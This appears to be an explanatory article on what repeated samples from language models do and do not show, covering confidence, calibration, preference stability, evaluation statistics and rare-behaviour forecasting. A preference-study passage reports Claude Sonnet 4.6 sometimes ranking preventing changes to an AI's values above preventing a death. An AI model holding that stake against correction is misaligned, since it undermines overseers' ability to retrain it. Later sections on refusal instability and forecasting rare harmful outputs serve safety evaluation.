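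The case for crediting the model is stronger when the output is long. Choosing between two answers takes one yes-or-no decision, so a checker can determine the answer by itself. A proof checker cannot write proofs, but it can pick one of 10,000 candidates, which takes the equivalent of about 13 such decisions (log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3). Picking out a particular 200-token proof from all possible strings of that length, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would take more than 3,300. Almost everything in the chosen proof therefore came from the model.

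However, a model can write a correct proof without recognising that it is correct. If the model wrote one valid proof and 9,999 invalid ones and was equally ready to submit any of them, the judgment came from the checker. A "considered answer" seems to require some judgment, so on this view the proof is the considered answer of the combined system, even though the model wrote every line.

When a model judges its own candidate answers, generation and judging use the same parameters. The selected answer is then the model's considered answer under a longer procedure, much like one it revises after checking. This is not the case if the judge is a separately trained network, as in Cobbe and colleagues' work, or a reward model ten times the generator's size, as in Liao and colleagues' work.

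Self-judgment is usually weaker than an external test, because the flaws that lead a model to write a wrong argument may also lead it to accept that argument. Samanta and colleagues found that existing self-correction methods can introduce more errors than they fix. A model's probabilities for its own text are also a poor guide. When Wang and colleagues weighted each PaLM-540B vote by the reply's length-adjusted probability, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1 per cent, no better than the 74.4 per cent from counting votes equally.

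A researcher can separate the two contributions by choosing from the same candidates three times, first at random, then by the model's own preference, and then by an external test. The Codex results described earlier allow a rough comparison. Choosing among 100 samples by the model's average log-probability gained about 7 points over a single sample, while choosing by unit tests gained about 40. A current model that could read and compare its candidates would probably recover more of the gap, but Chen and colleagues used only log-probability to measure the model's preference.

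## Whether the spread of sampled answers shows what a model believes

Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in 70 of 100 samples. It is tempting to conclude that the model is 70 per cent confident in Canberra, but the count only shows how often the model writes that answer. People use "confidence" for at least three different quantities:

- Sampled frequency is the share of replies that give a particular answer to one prompt under fixed settings.
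- Stated confidence is the figure a model writes when someone asks how sure it is.
- Accuracy is how often answers of a given kind are correct. A single answer is either right or wrong, so measuring accuracy takes many questions.

Frequencies or stated confidences are *calibrated* if they match accuracy, so that answers rated at 70 per cent are correct 70 per cent of the time. Sampling doesn't guarantee calibration. In the prime-number example, the wrong answer "Yes" makes up 55 per cent of samples at temperature 1 and 71 per cent at temperature 0.5, although the model has the same information about 3,599 at both settings.

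### What models state about their confidence

The confidence a model should state depends on when it states it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the chance of answering a question correctly, given only the question, from the chance that a particular answer is correct, given the reasoning that led to it. When the model in the prime-number example reasons first, it is right 67 per cent of the time, so a calibrated estimate made before reasoning would be 67 per cent. Once the model has multiplied 59 by 61 and written "No", the estimate should be close to 100 per cent. A sampled frequency can therefore differ from the confidence a model states after answering without either being wrong.

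Models often state too much confidence in their answers. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that most stated confidence figures were multiples of 5 between 80 and 100 per cent. Asking for several guesses with a probability for each reduced the error. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models are overconfident too, especially on question sets where their accuracy is low. A model that always states 90 per cent confidence, for instance, is overconfident by 5 points where its accuracy is 85 per cent and by 50 points where its accuracy is 40 per cent.

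A model's stated confidence also depends on how someone asks for it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three formats, including a whole number from 0 to 100, and concluded that stated confidence is not a stable property of a model.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question and then had to commit to their answer or abstain. Their stated confidence was more closely related to this decision than to whether the answer was correct. It still carried some information about correctness. In four of seven tests on reasoning models, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than a measure based on token probabilities.

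### Requests for random answers

Tasks whose prompts specify the correct frequencies give the clearest evidence that how often a model samples an answer does not measure its confidence in that answer. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) asked models for random numbers between 0 and 1. The results were skewed, and instruction tuning increased the error.

More capable models have the same problem. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini and Qwen3 models for one random value per call, such as a digit, a number between 0 and 1, or a value from a bell curve. They collected 1,024 samples for each distribution. The samples differed from the targets by more than chance could plausibly explain, even for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Changing the temperature or the truncation settings didn't fix this. With reasoning switched off,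 Qwen3 answered 42 every time it was asked to pick a number from 1 to 100.

In another test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played a security agent that had to inspect one of four servers. The model was instructed to choose each server with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. It chose server C in 70 per cent of calls and B in 30 per cent, and almost never chose A or D. An attacker who noticed this could attack D and succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent against a truly random patrol. The 70 per cent for server C doesn't measure the model's confidence that C is the right choice, because the prompt made all four equally good, and Gu and colleagues report that strong models can identify random inspection as the best strategy.

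The models had trouble producing randomness on their own, but when the prompt supplied a random number between 0 and 1, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters converted it into a random digit well enough to pass the statistical test.

Post-training seems to make the problem much worse. When asked for a random digit without reasoning, the post-trained model OLMo3-7B-Think gave "3" a probability of 69 per cent. Its base model gave each digit a probability of between 5 and 14 per cent.

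### The gap between describing and sampling

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) studied this effect of post-training in more detail in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They ran most tasks 200 times on GPT-4o at temperature 1. When the prompt asked for A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with a probability of 30 per cent, the model output A every time. When the prompt asked for a random number from 1 to 100, the model output 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it output 37 in 52 per cent of calls.

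Jang and colleagues say that the random draw "does not exist". Each reply is still a draw from the model's probabilities, but these are so concentrated that the draws hardly vary. On some tasks, the top token's logit was more than 14 above the next one. A 70–30 split requires a gap of only ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. The temperature would have to be about 17 to reduce the gap that much, but the API accepts a maximum of 2.

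The researchers compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the two sets match exactly and 1 when they don't overlap. A model that always answers A when it should do so 70 per cent of the time has a distance of 0.3. The table gives averages over five tasks.

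| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The average distance rose after tuning in every model family, although the base models were also inaccurate samplers and the tuned Llama model did better than its base on the 70–30 task. In OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Extra training alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because a Qwen model with much more pretraining, mostly on code, did slightly better than the ordinary base model.

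When GPT-4o described the requested distribution in a single reply instead of sampling from it, the average distance fell from 0.52 to 0.03. This is unsurprising because the prompt already contained the percentages. Opinion surveys are a better test because the model has to supply the percentages itself.

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, which is called silicon sampling. They prompt the model to answer as each of many invented people, then count the replies. Jang and colleagues tried this with 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party. In a smaller test with 50 repeated calls, the model gave the same answer every time for 57 per cent of the pairs of persona and question. Many real people who fit the same description disagree with one another, though any one of them might be just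 as consistent as the model.

The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. When the model estimated how the public had answered, in one reply and without personas, the distance was 0.22. The model therefore had information about public disagreement that its sampled answers did not reflect.

### Why post-training narrows the output

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the narrowing to the people who rate responses during preference training. People tend to like familiar, predictable text, and the researchers call this preference typicality bias. They model the reward that training maximizes as

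r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p(y | x) + noise.

Here r_true is the real quality of reply y to prompt x, p is the base model's probability for the reply, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the result of post-training gives

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β,

where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model and ∝ means "proportional to". If several replies are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, and q is the power distribution described earlier. Suppose three equally good jokes have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is twice β, the power is 3 and the probabilities become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The model then tells the same joke most of the time, although the raters had no reason of quality to prefer it.

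Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a preference dataset. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

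This is good evidence of the bias, but it doesn't show how much of the narrowing the bias causes. Jang and colleagues' results also point to other causes. OLMo-2's sampling got worse during training on example responses, before any preference training, and Mistral's developers describe a process without reinforcement learning from human ratings.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no retraining, called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several responses and a probability for each. In their example, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same joke, while a single request for five jokes with probabilities produced five different ones. They argue that the model still gives the most typical reply, but that a typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list. In creative writing, the method's outputs were 1.6 to 2.1 times as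 diverse as those from direct requests, and it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

The probabilities in such a list are not degrees of belief either. When Claude Sonnet 4 listed US states with probabilities, its average probabilities over ten trials closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large collection of training text. *Hearsay or Fact?* points out that a match like this is about how often an answer occurs, not how likely a claim is to be true.

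### What agreement between samples can detect

Counting samples can still help to identify answers that a model has made up. If the model has no reliable information to draw on, it may invent a different detail each time. Replies can also differ only in wording, so a useful measure has to compare meanings. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced one in 2023, called semantic entropy. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the procedure:

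1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A second model compares the answers, and a program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The program calculates the share pₖ of the answers that fall into each group k.
4. It computes the entropy, H = −(sum over groups of pₖ × ln pₖ).

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. If each wording counts separately, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 1.28. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.80. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. A high value is a warning that the answer may be unreliable.

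In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect confabulations, meaning arbitrary false answers that change from one sample to the next. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes their results as strong across tasks and on new kinds of prompts. The main drawback was the computation needed to draw many samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a way to estimate semantic entropy that performed equally well with 41 per cent fewer samples on average.

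Semantic entropy did much worse in a later test. *BEACON* (2026) reports that it scored 0.595 on its own, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that combined it with 30 other signals scored 0.825. *BEACON* promotes the combined detector and uses its own set of test questions, so the gap may be a different size on other tests. Still, the result shows that semantic entropy can perform poorly outside the tests that made it well known.

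### Errors that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model always makes. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Sydney" every time, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if every answer were "Canberra". *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes that the measure depends only on the model's distribution of answers, which contains no separate record of the truth.

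*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors, which it defines as cases where the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all share its meaning. Such errors are not rare. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. For about 12 per cent of the model's hallucinations, all ten answers were identical.

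Samples sometimes all agree by chance. If a model gives one answer 90 per cent of the time, that answer will appear in all ten samples about 35 per cent of the time, and more samples would reveal the alternatives. More samples won't help if the model almost never gives another answer. Post-training could make this problem worse by concentrating probability on one answer without making it more accurate. The SQuAD paper proposes the opposite, training a model to vary its answers when it is unsure.

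### Stable answers and reworded questions

An answer that stays the same across samples can still change when someone rewords the question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave models the original and five paraphrases of each multiple-choice question. In 15 to 30 per cent of cases, a model chose at least two different answers.

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measures stability across wordings as the share of a prompt's wordings that produce the most common answer. If four of six wordings lead to "Yes" and two lead to "No", the score is 0.67. Each wording might repeat its answer in all of 100 samples, and sampling with only one wording would then miss the disagreement.

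Very small changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey to language models and sometimes got different distributions of answers depending on whether "God" had a capital letter or "organisation" had an s or a z. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, cites a study by Oh and Demberg in which trivial changes, such as new labels for the options, could change answers more than 70 per cent of the time.

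Not every model is this sensitive to every change. In the survey experiment, Jang and colleagues found that altering spaces, punctuation and the opening of the prompt had almost no effect on GPT-4o, but changing the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona had a large effect. With these changes, answers that had been nearly fixed began to vary, and the average distance from the real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The differences between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to those between the real parties. The added variation therefore carried information that sampling with one fixed prompt had hidden.

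Sampled frequency is a poor measure of belief, even when it is very stable, because it applies only to one exact prompt. A belief about the capital of Australia should not depend on how someone words the question.

### One character among many

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, go further and argue that no single view lies behind the samples. In their account, a language model is a simulator that can continue a conversation as any of a vast number of characters, which it has learned from novels, interviews, biographies and other text. It maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, which they call a superposition, and each new piece of text narrows the range.

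Their main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot asked to do the same without naming the object instead makes up each answer as it goes, consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits those answers, but regenerating that reply may produce a different object that fits equally well. This could not happen if the chatbot had chosen one at the start.

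Shanahan and colleagues compare the object to the chatbot's character. They say there is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath. On this view, getting "Canberra" in 70 of 100 replies shows that characters who would say it have about 70 per cent of the probability in that conversation.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim about hidden choices. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models had to choose a secret word for a game of Hangman, or a secret illness while playing a patient for a medical student. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, the model revealed its secret. In each of the others, it answered whether the secret was a particular one of five candidates, all of which fit the conversation. The model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and rejected the other candidates.

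When the models had only the public conversation in context, they passed in 2 to 26 per cent of runs. When their earlier reasoning also stayed in context, they passed in 82 to 98 per cent of Hangman runs and 16 to 82 per cent of patient runs. Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model without private memory can't reliably succeed. If two secrets fit the public conversation equally well, the model's probabilities for the next reply are the same whichever one it is supposed to have chosen.

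These results support the description of the guessing game, but they are weaker evidence about beliefs and values. A person who forgot a secret word between turns would fail the same test but could still have firm opinions. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could keep its chosen object in a hidden monologue. Their paper focuses on base models, so it leaves open how far post-training can settle a model on one character.

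### Stable dispositions with noise

On the opposing interpretation, a post-trained model has stable dispositions, and samples reveal them with some noise. The narrowing of outputs after post-training fits this view, although a strong tendency to say 42 is hardly a value. The best-known evidence comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which argues that language models develop coherent preferences as they get larger. The paper attributes these preferences more to scale than to post-training.

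They had 23 models make choices between pairs of outcomes, taken from a list of about 500, and fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a random spread σ. The chance of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a model chooses A in 70 of 100 samples, the difference in average utility is about half the combined spread. On this interpretation, the 70 per cent measures how strong the preference is relative to the noise. It doesn't mean that the model is 70 per cent sure A is better.

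The fit improved with model size. Inconsistent cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test of coherence. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a series of seven comparisons if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed 41 per cent of the series with reasoning off and 59 per cent with it on. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, passing 54 and 74 per cent.

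The test can err in both directions, because one small dip fails a whole series, while a model that always chose the same side would pass. Still, the results make it hard to treat the fitted utilities as a full account of a model's preferences, and they suggest that immediate answers are a worse guide to those preferences than reasoned ones.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's preferences hold when its task changes. They gave five models the same choices with no stated context and during the writing of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 50 outcomes, the overall rankings in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied, and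 for a typical pair the highest rate was about 2.5 times the lowest.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death, depending on the context. It did so for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

Random noise doesn't explain these shifts. In a related experiment on country rankings, changing the context had a significant effect on Llama-3.3-70B in 37 per cent of comparisons, against 10 per cent for paraphrasing and 5 per cent for changing the temperature. All five models also shifted in the same way, ranking countries of the Global South higher in video scripts than they did on average, and countries of the Global North higher when the prompt gave no context. Leaving out the context therefore influences the answer too, so samples from such a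 prompt don't show an underlying view that is independent of context.

The stable overall ranking is evidence for lasting dispositions, while the systematic changes within it fit the view that context selects among characters. A simpler explanation for the changes is that the models may have been writing what they guessed the task called for. A ghostwriter might likewise express different preferences in a Reddit post and a school essay to meet the reader's or client's expectations, without changing their mind. Trhlik and colleagues did not test whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about the task.

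## Measuring a model's behaviour from repeated samples

The frequency of an answer describes how a model behaves under given conditions, even if it doesn't show what the model believes. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) recommends estimating this frequency from many runs of the same prompt, each in a new session with no earlier context.

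Suppose a researcher asks a reasoning model whether 3,599 is prime and gets the correct answer, "No", in 14 of 20 runs. The estimated rate is 0.70, but another 20 runs might easily give 12 or 16. The standard error is the usual measure of this uncertainty. For a rate p estimated from n independent samples,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For an observed rate of 0.7 in 20 runs, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or 0.102. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, or ±0.20, so the result is consistent with rates from about 0.50 to 0.90. At the same observed rate, 100 runs would narrow the margin to ±0.09 and 1,000 runs to ±0.03.

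### Small numbers of runs

The formula becomes unreliable when n is small or the rate is close to 0 or 1. If all 20 runs gave "No", the standard error would be zero, as if the rate were certainly 100 per cent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated data. With 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time, and it did worse with fewer. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

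(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 14 successes in 20, this gives 0.48 to 0.85. For 20 in 20, it gives 0.84 to 1.

Tests of AI agents often involve very few runs because each one is expensive. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had completed it.

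Three successes show that the model can complete the attack, but the Wilson interval for its success rate is wide, from 11 to 60 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, had no successes in ten attempts, which gives an overlapping interval of 0 to 28 per cent. The average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, uses more of the information in each attempt. The results apply only to a network without active defenders and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, and the institute expects that a larger budget would improve them.

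*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts a month later, up from 3 of 10. This apparent doubling is weak evidence of progress, because a gap at least this large would appear 37 per cent of the time if the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts. The results on a second simulated network are better evidence, because the earlier version had failed to complete it and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

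### More questions or more samples

Most evaluations use many questions, which adds a second source of chance. A different set of questions might have been easier or harder. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score (the square of the standard error) is

(V_questions + V_samples / K) / n.

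V_questions measures how much the model's success rate varies from question to question, and V_samples measures how much, on average, its answers to a single question vary. Drawing more samples per question reduces only the V_samples term, while adding questions reduces both terms.

In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V_questions 1/12 and V_samples 1/6. With 100 questions, the standard errors are as follows.

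| Samples per question | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 |

Asking 400 questions once each would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, with the same number of model calls as asking 100 questions four times. A common mistake is to treat 400 answers to 100 questions as 400 independent results, which also gives a standard error of 2.5 points when the true figure is 3.5.

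Lowering the temperature is not a good way to reduce the variation. With greedy decoding, the model in the same example gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variation between samples but triples the variation between questions, so the total is the same as with one sample at temperature 1. Greedy decoding can also change the average score. If the success rates on a true-or-false test were spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 at temperature 1, the average would be 67 per cent, and greedy decoding would raise it to 75 per cent.

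Repeating questions can waste model calls. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance on the MMLU exam questions. A plan that used two-thirds of its calls to repeat questions had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as one that used new questions first.

New questions help less if they closely resemble the old ones. GSM-Symbolic creates variants of school word problems by filling in templates. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) compared sets of 100 problems taken from different numbers of templates. The standard deviation of scores across sets was 2.65 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each.

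Repeats are much more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels much of the variation between questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the remaining variation usually came more from sampling than from the choice of questions. If a researcher compares only overall scores on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50 per cent must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and averaging many samples of each problem as well lowers it further, to between 2 and 4.

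### Scores that change between runs

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. The researchers ran seven models 16 to 128 times on each of six tests. The table gives results for three of the models on GSM8K and HumanEval, with 128 sampled runs each.

| Model | Test | Greedy score | Average sampled score | Standard deviation | Best run minus worst |
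|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 84.5 | 83.8 | 0.77 | 2.5 |
| | HumanEval | 89.6 | 84.1 | 2.65 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 67.6 | 64.4 | 2.50 | 13.4 |
| | HumanEval | 58.5 | 31.8 | 3.62 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.74 | 11.3 |
| | HumanEval | 67.7 | 48.2 | 4.68 | 27.4 |

Scores on multiple-choice questions varied much less, with gaps of 1 to 3 points between the best and worst runs. This gap exaggerates the usual variation because it grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better guide.

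Some of the standard deviations are larger than independent sampling can explain. With 164 problems and an average score of 48.2 per cent, independent answers would give a standard deviation of at most 3.9 points, but Qwen2-7B's was 4.68. Either something else changed between runs, or answers within a run were not independent.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling could also change which model scored higher. On GSM8K, it reversed the order of three of the 21 pairs of models. Qwen2-7B beat Yi-1.5-9B by 83.5 to 82.9 with greedy decoding, but scored nine points lower on average with sampling.

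Creative tasks have no correct answer to limit how much responses vary. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) collected 12,000 responses to a request for unusual uses of plastic bottles. Differences between responses from the same model to the same prompt accounted for 10.6 to 33.7 per cent of the total variance. Part of that variation may come from changes on the provider's servers. Still, someone comparing two prompts with one response each could easily mistake chance for an effect of the wording.

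### Whether refusals hold

Safety tests often send each harmful request once and record whether the model refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how stable that result is by sending 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

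Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of requests received more than one label. That share would grow with more runs. If a model complies with a request 5 per cent of the time and otherwise refuses, five runs have a 23 per cent chance of showing both outcomes, and 20 runs have a 64 per cent chance. A stricter measure, which counts only requests for which fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, gives 7 to 12 per cent.

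The labels are also uncertain. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32 per cent of requests had more than one label with one judge model and 27 per cent with another. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and 89 per cent of them failed the stricter measure, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Much of the instability therefore involves requests for copyrighted text, where it is unclear whether the model should refuse.

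For Llama, a single response matched the most common label 98.7 per cent of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample per request for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. These sample sizes are reasonable for finding the most common label, but a safety test may need to detect less common responses. A model that refuses a request 19 times in 20 would be labelled as refusing, yet someone who sent that request 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one compliant answer.

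### Rare behaviour

If a model shows a behaviour at rate p, the probability that it appears in none of n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the formula for pass@k. At a rate of 3 per cent, 100 samples would contain no occurrence about 5 per cent of the time, so seeing none in 100 samples is good evidence only that the rate is below about 3 per cent. More generally, seeing none in n samples gives an upper bound on the rate of roughly 3/n at 95 per cent confidence.

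If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 responses, a researcher who draws 100 samples has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. But it would occur about 1,000 times in a million uses. The researcher would need about 3,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and about 100,000 to estimate its rate to within 20 per cent.

These figures are for a single prompt, or for a random sample of the prompts that users send. A test may contain a few thousand prompts, while a widely used model receives billions of queries a day, some of them much more likely to cause a failure than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst of those prompts will be. They give each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities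 p₁ to pₙ, and each gets one response, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The largest probabilities often contribute most of this risk, and they grow fairly regularly as the number of prompts increases. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 should have a probability of about 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10⁻¹.

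To make such a forecast from one test set, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They rely on a result from the statistics of extreme values, which suggests that for high scores

ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the share they need, such as one prompt in 100,000.

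The researchers tested the method on Anthropic models, using requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. To avoid drawing many samples, they usually calculated the probability of a specific harmful sentence directly from its token probabilities. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

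One exact sentence also covers only a small part of what a harmful response might say. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times as large as the test sets, and both drew their prompts from the same source. A forecast for billions of queries would have to extrapolate much further. It would also fail if users started asking different things, as people trying to get around a model's safeguards often do.

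### Finding examples of rare outputs

A forecast of how often a behaviour will occur doesn't show what it will look like. For that, researchers need examples in their natural proportions. If p(y) is the probability of response y, and S is the set of responses that show the behaviour, then the distribution they want is

p(y | S) = p(y) / p(S) for responses in S, and zero for all others,

where p(S) is the total probability of the behaviour. Sampling normally and discarding everything outside S gives exactly this distribution, but each example takes 1 / p(S) draws on average. For a behaviour with a rate of one in 100,000, that is 100,000 draws.

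Asking a model for a behaviour easily makes it more common, but the examples may then differ from those that occur naturally. In *PosteriorBench* (November 2026), Xun, Johnson and colleagues measure how serious this problem is. They drew 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, or one billion in total. A program searched the responses for seven features, such as a swear word or a Chinese character. From the results, they chose 21 tasks in which the feature appeared at rates from about one in 100,000 responses to one in ten.

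This collection provides real examples to compare with the output of any faster method. Xun and colleagues make this comparison using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. One direction measures whether the method covers the kinds of examples that occur naturally, and the other measures whether its examples are realistic. A method qualifies only if at least 10 per cent of its responses show the behaviour.

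No method was accurate while using little computation. Choosing a good system prompt, or adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, took relatively little computation but stopped improving after about 100,000 model calls. Training the model on its own naturally occurring examples kept improving and caught up with these methods after about a million calls, but collecting the examples requires the heavy sampling that a faster method is supposed to avoid.

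One task was to find answers to the question "what does 'get sandbagged' mean?" that contained a swear word. In some of the natural examples, the model tried to define the phrase and used the swear word in its explanation. With a selected system prompt, the model swore at the user instead, and altering its internal activity produced mostly gibberish. Someone who studied only the outputs from these last two methods would get the wrong idea of how the model fails.

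A good sampler could also measure the rate of a behaviour, through a method called importance sampling. If the sampler q produces response y with probability q(y), then

p(S) = average, over draws from q, of p(y) / q(y) for responses in S and zero for the rest.

A response that the sampler makes 1,000 times as common as normal counts for a thousandth as much in the estimate. The estimate will probably be too low if the sampler almost never produces some natural form of the behaviour. In the experiments, samplers with lower divergences estimated the rates more accurately.

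The main tests used one small model, responses of at most 50 tokens and features that a text search could find. In a few further tests, the low-compute methods also did poorly on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Every method did worse on two complex behaviours that only a judge model could identify, partly because the divergence builds up over longer responses.

### Comparing sets of outputs

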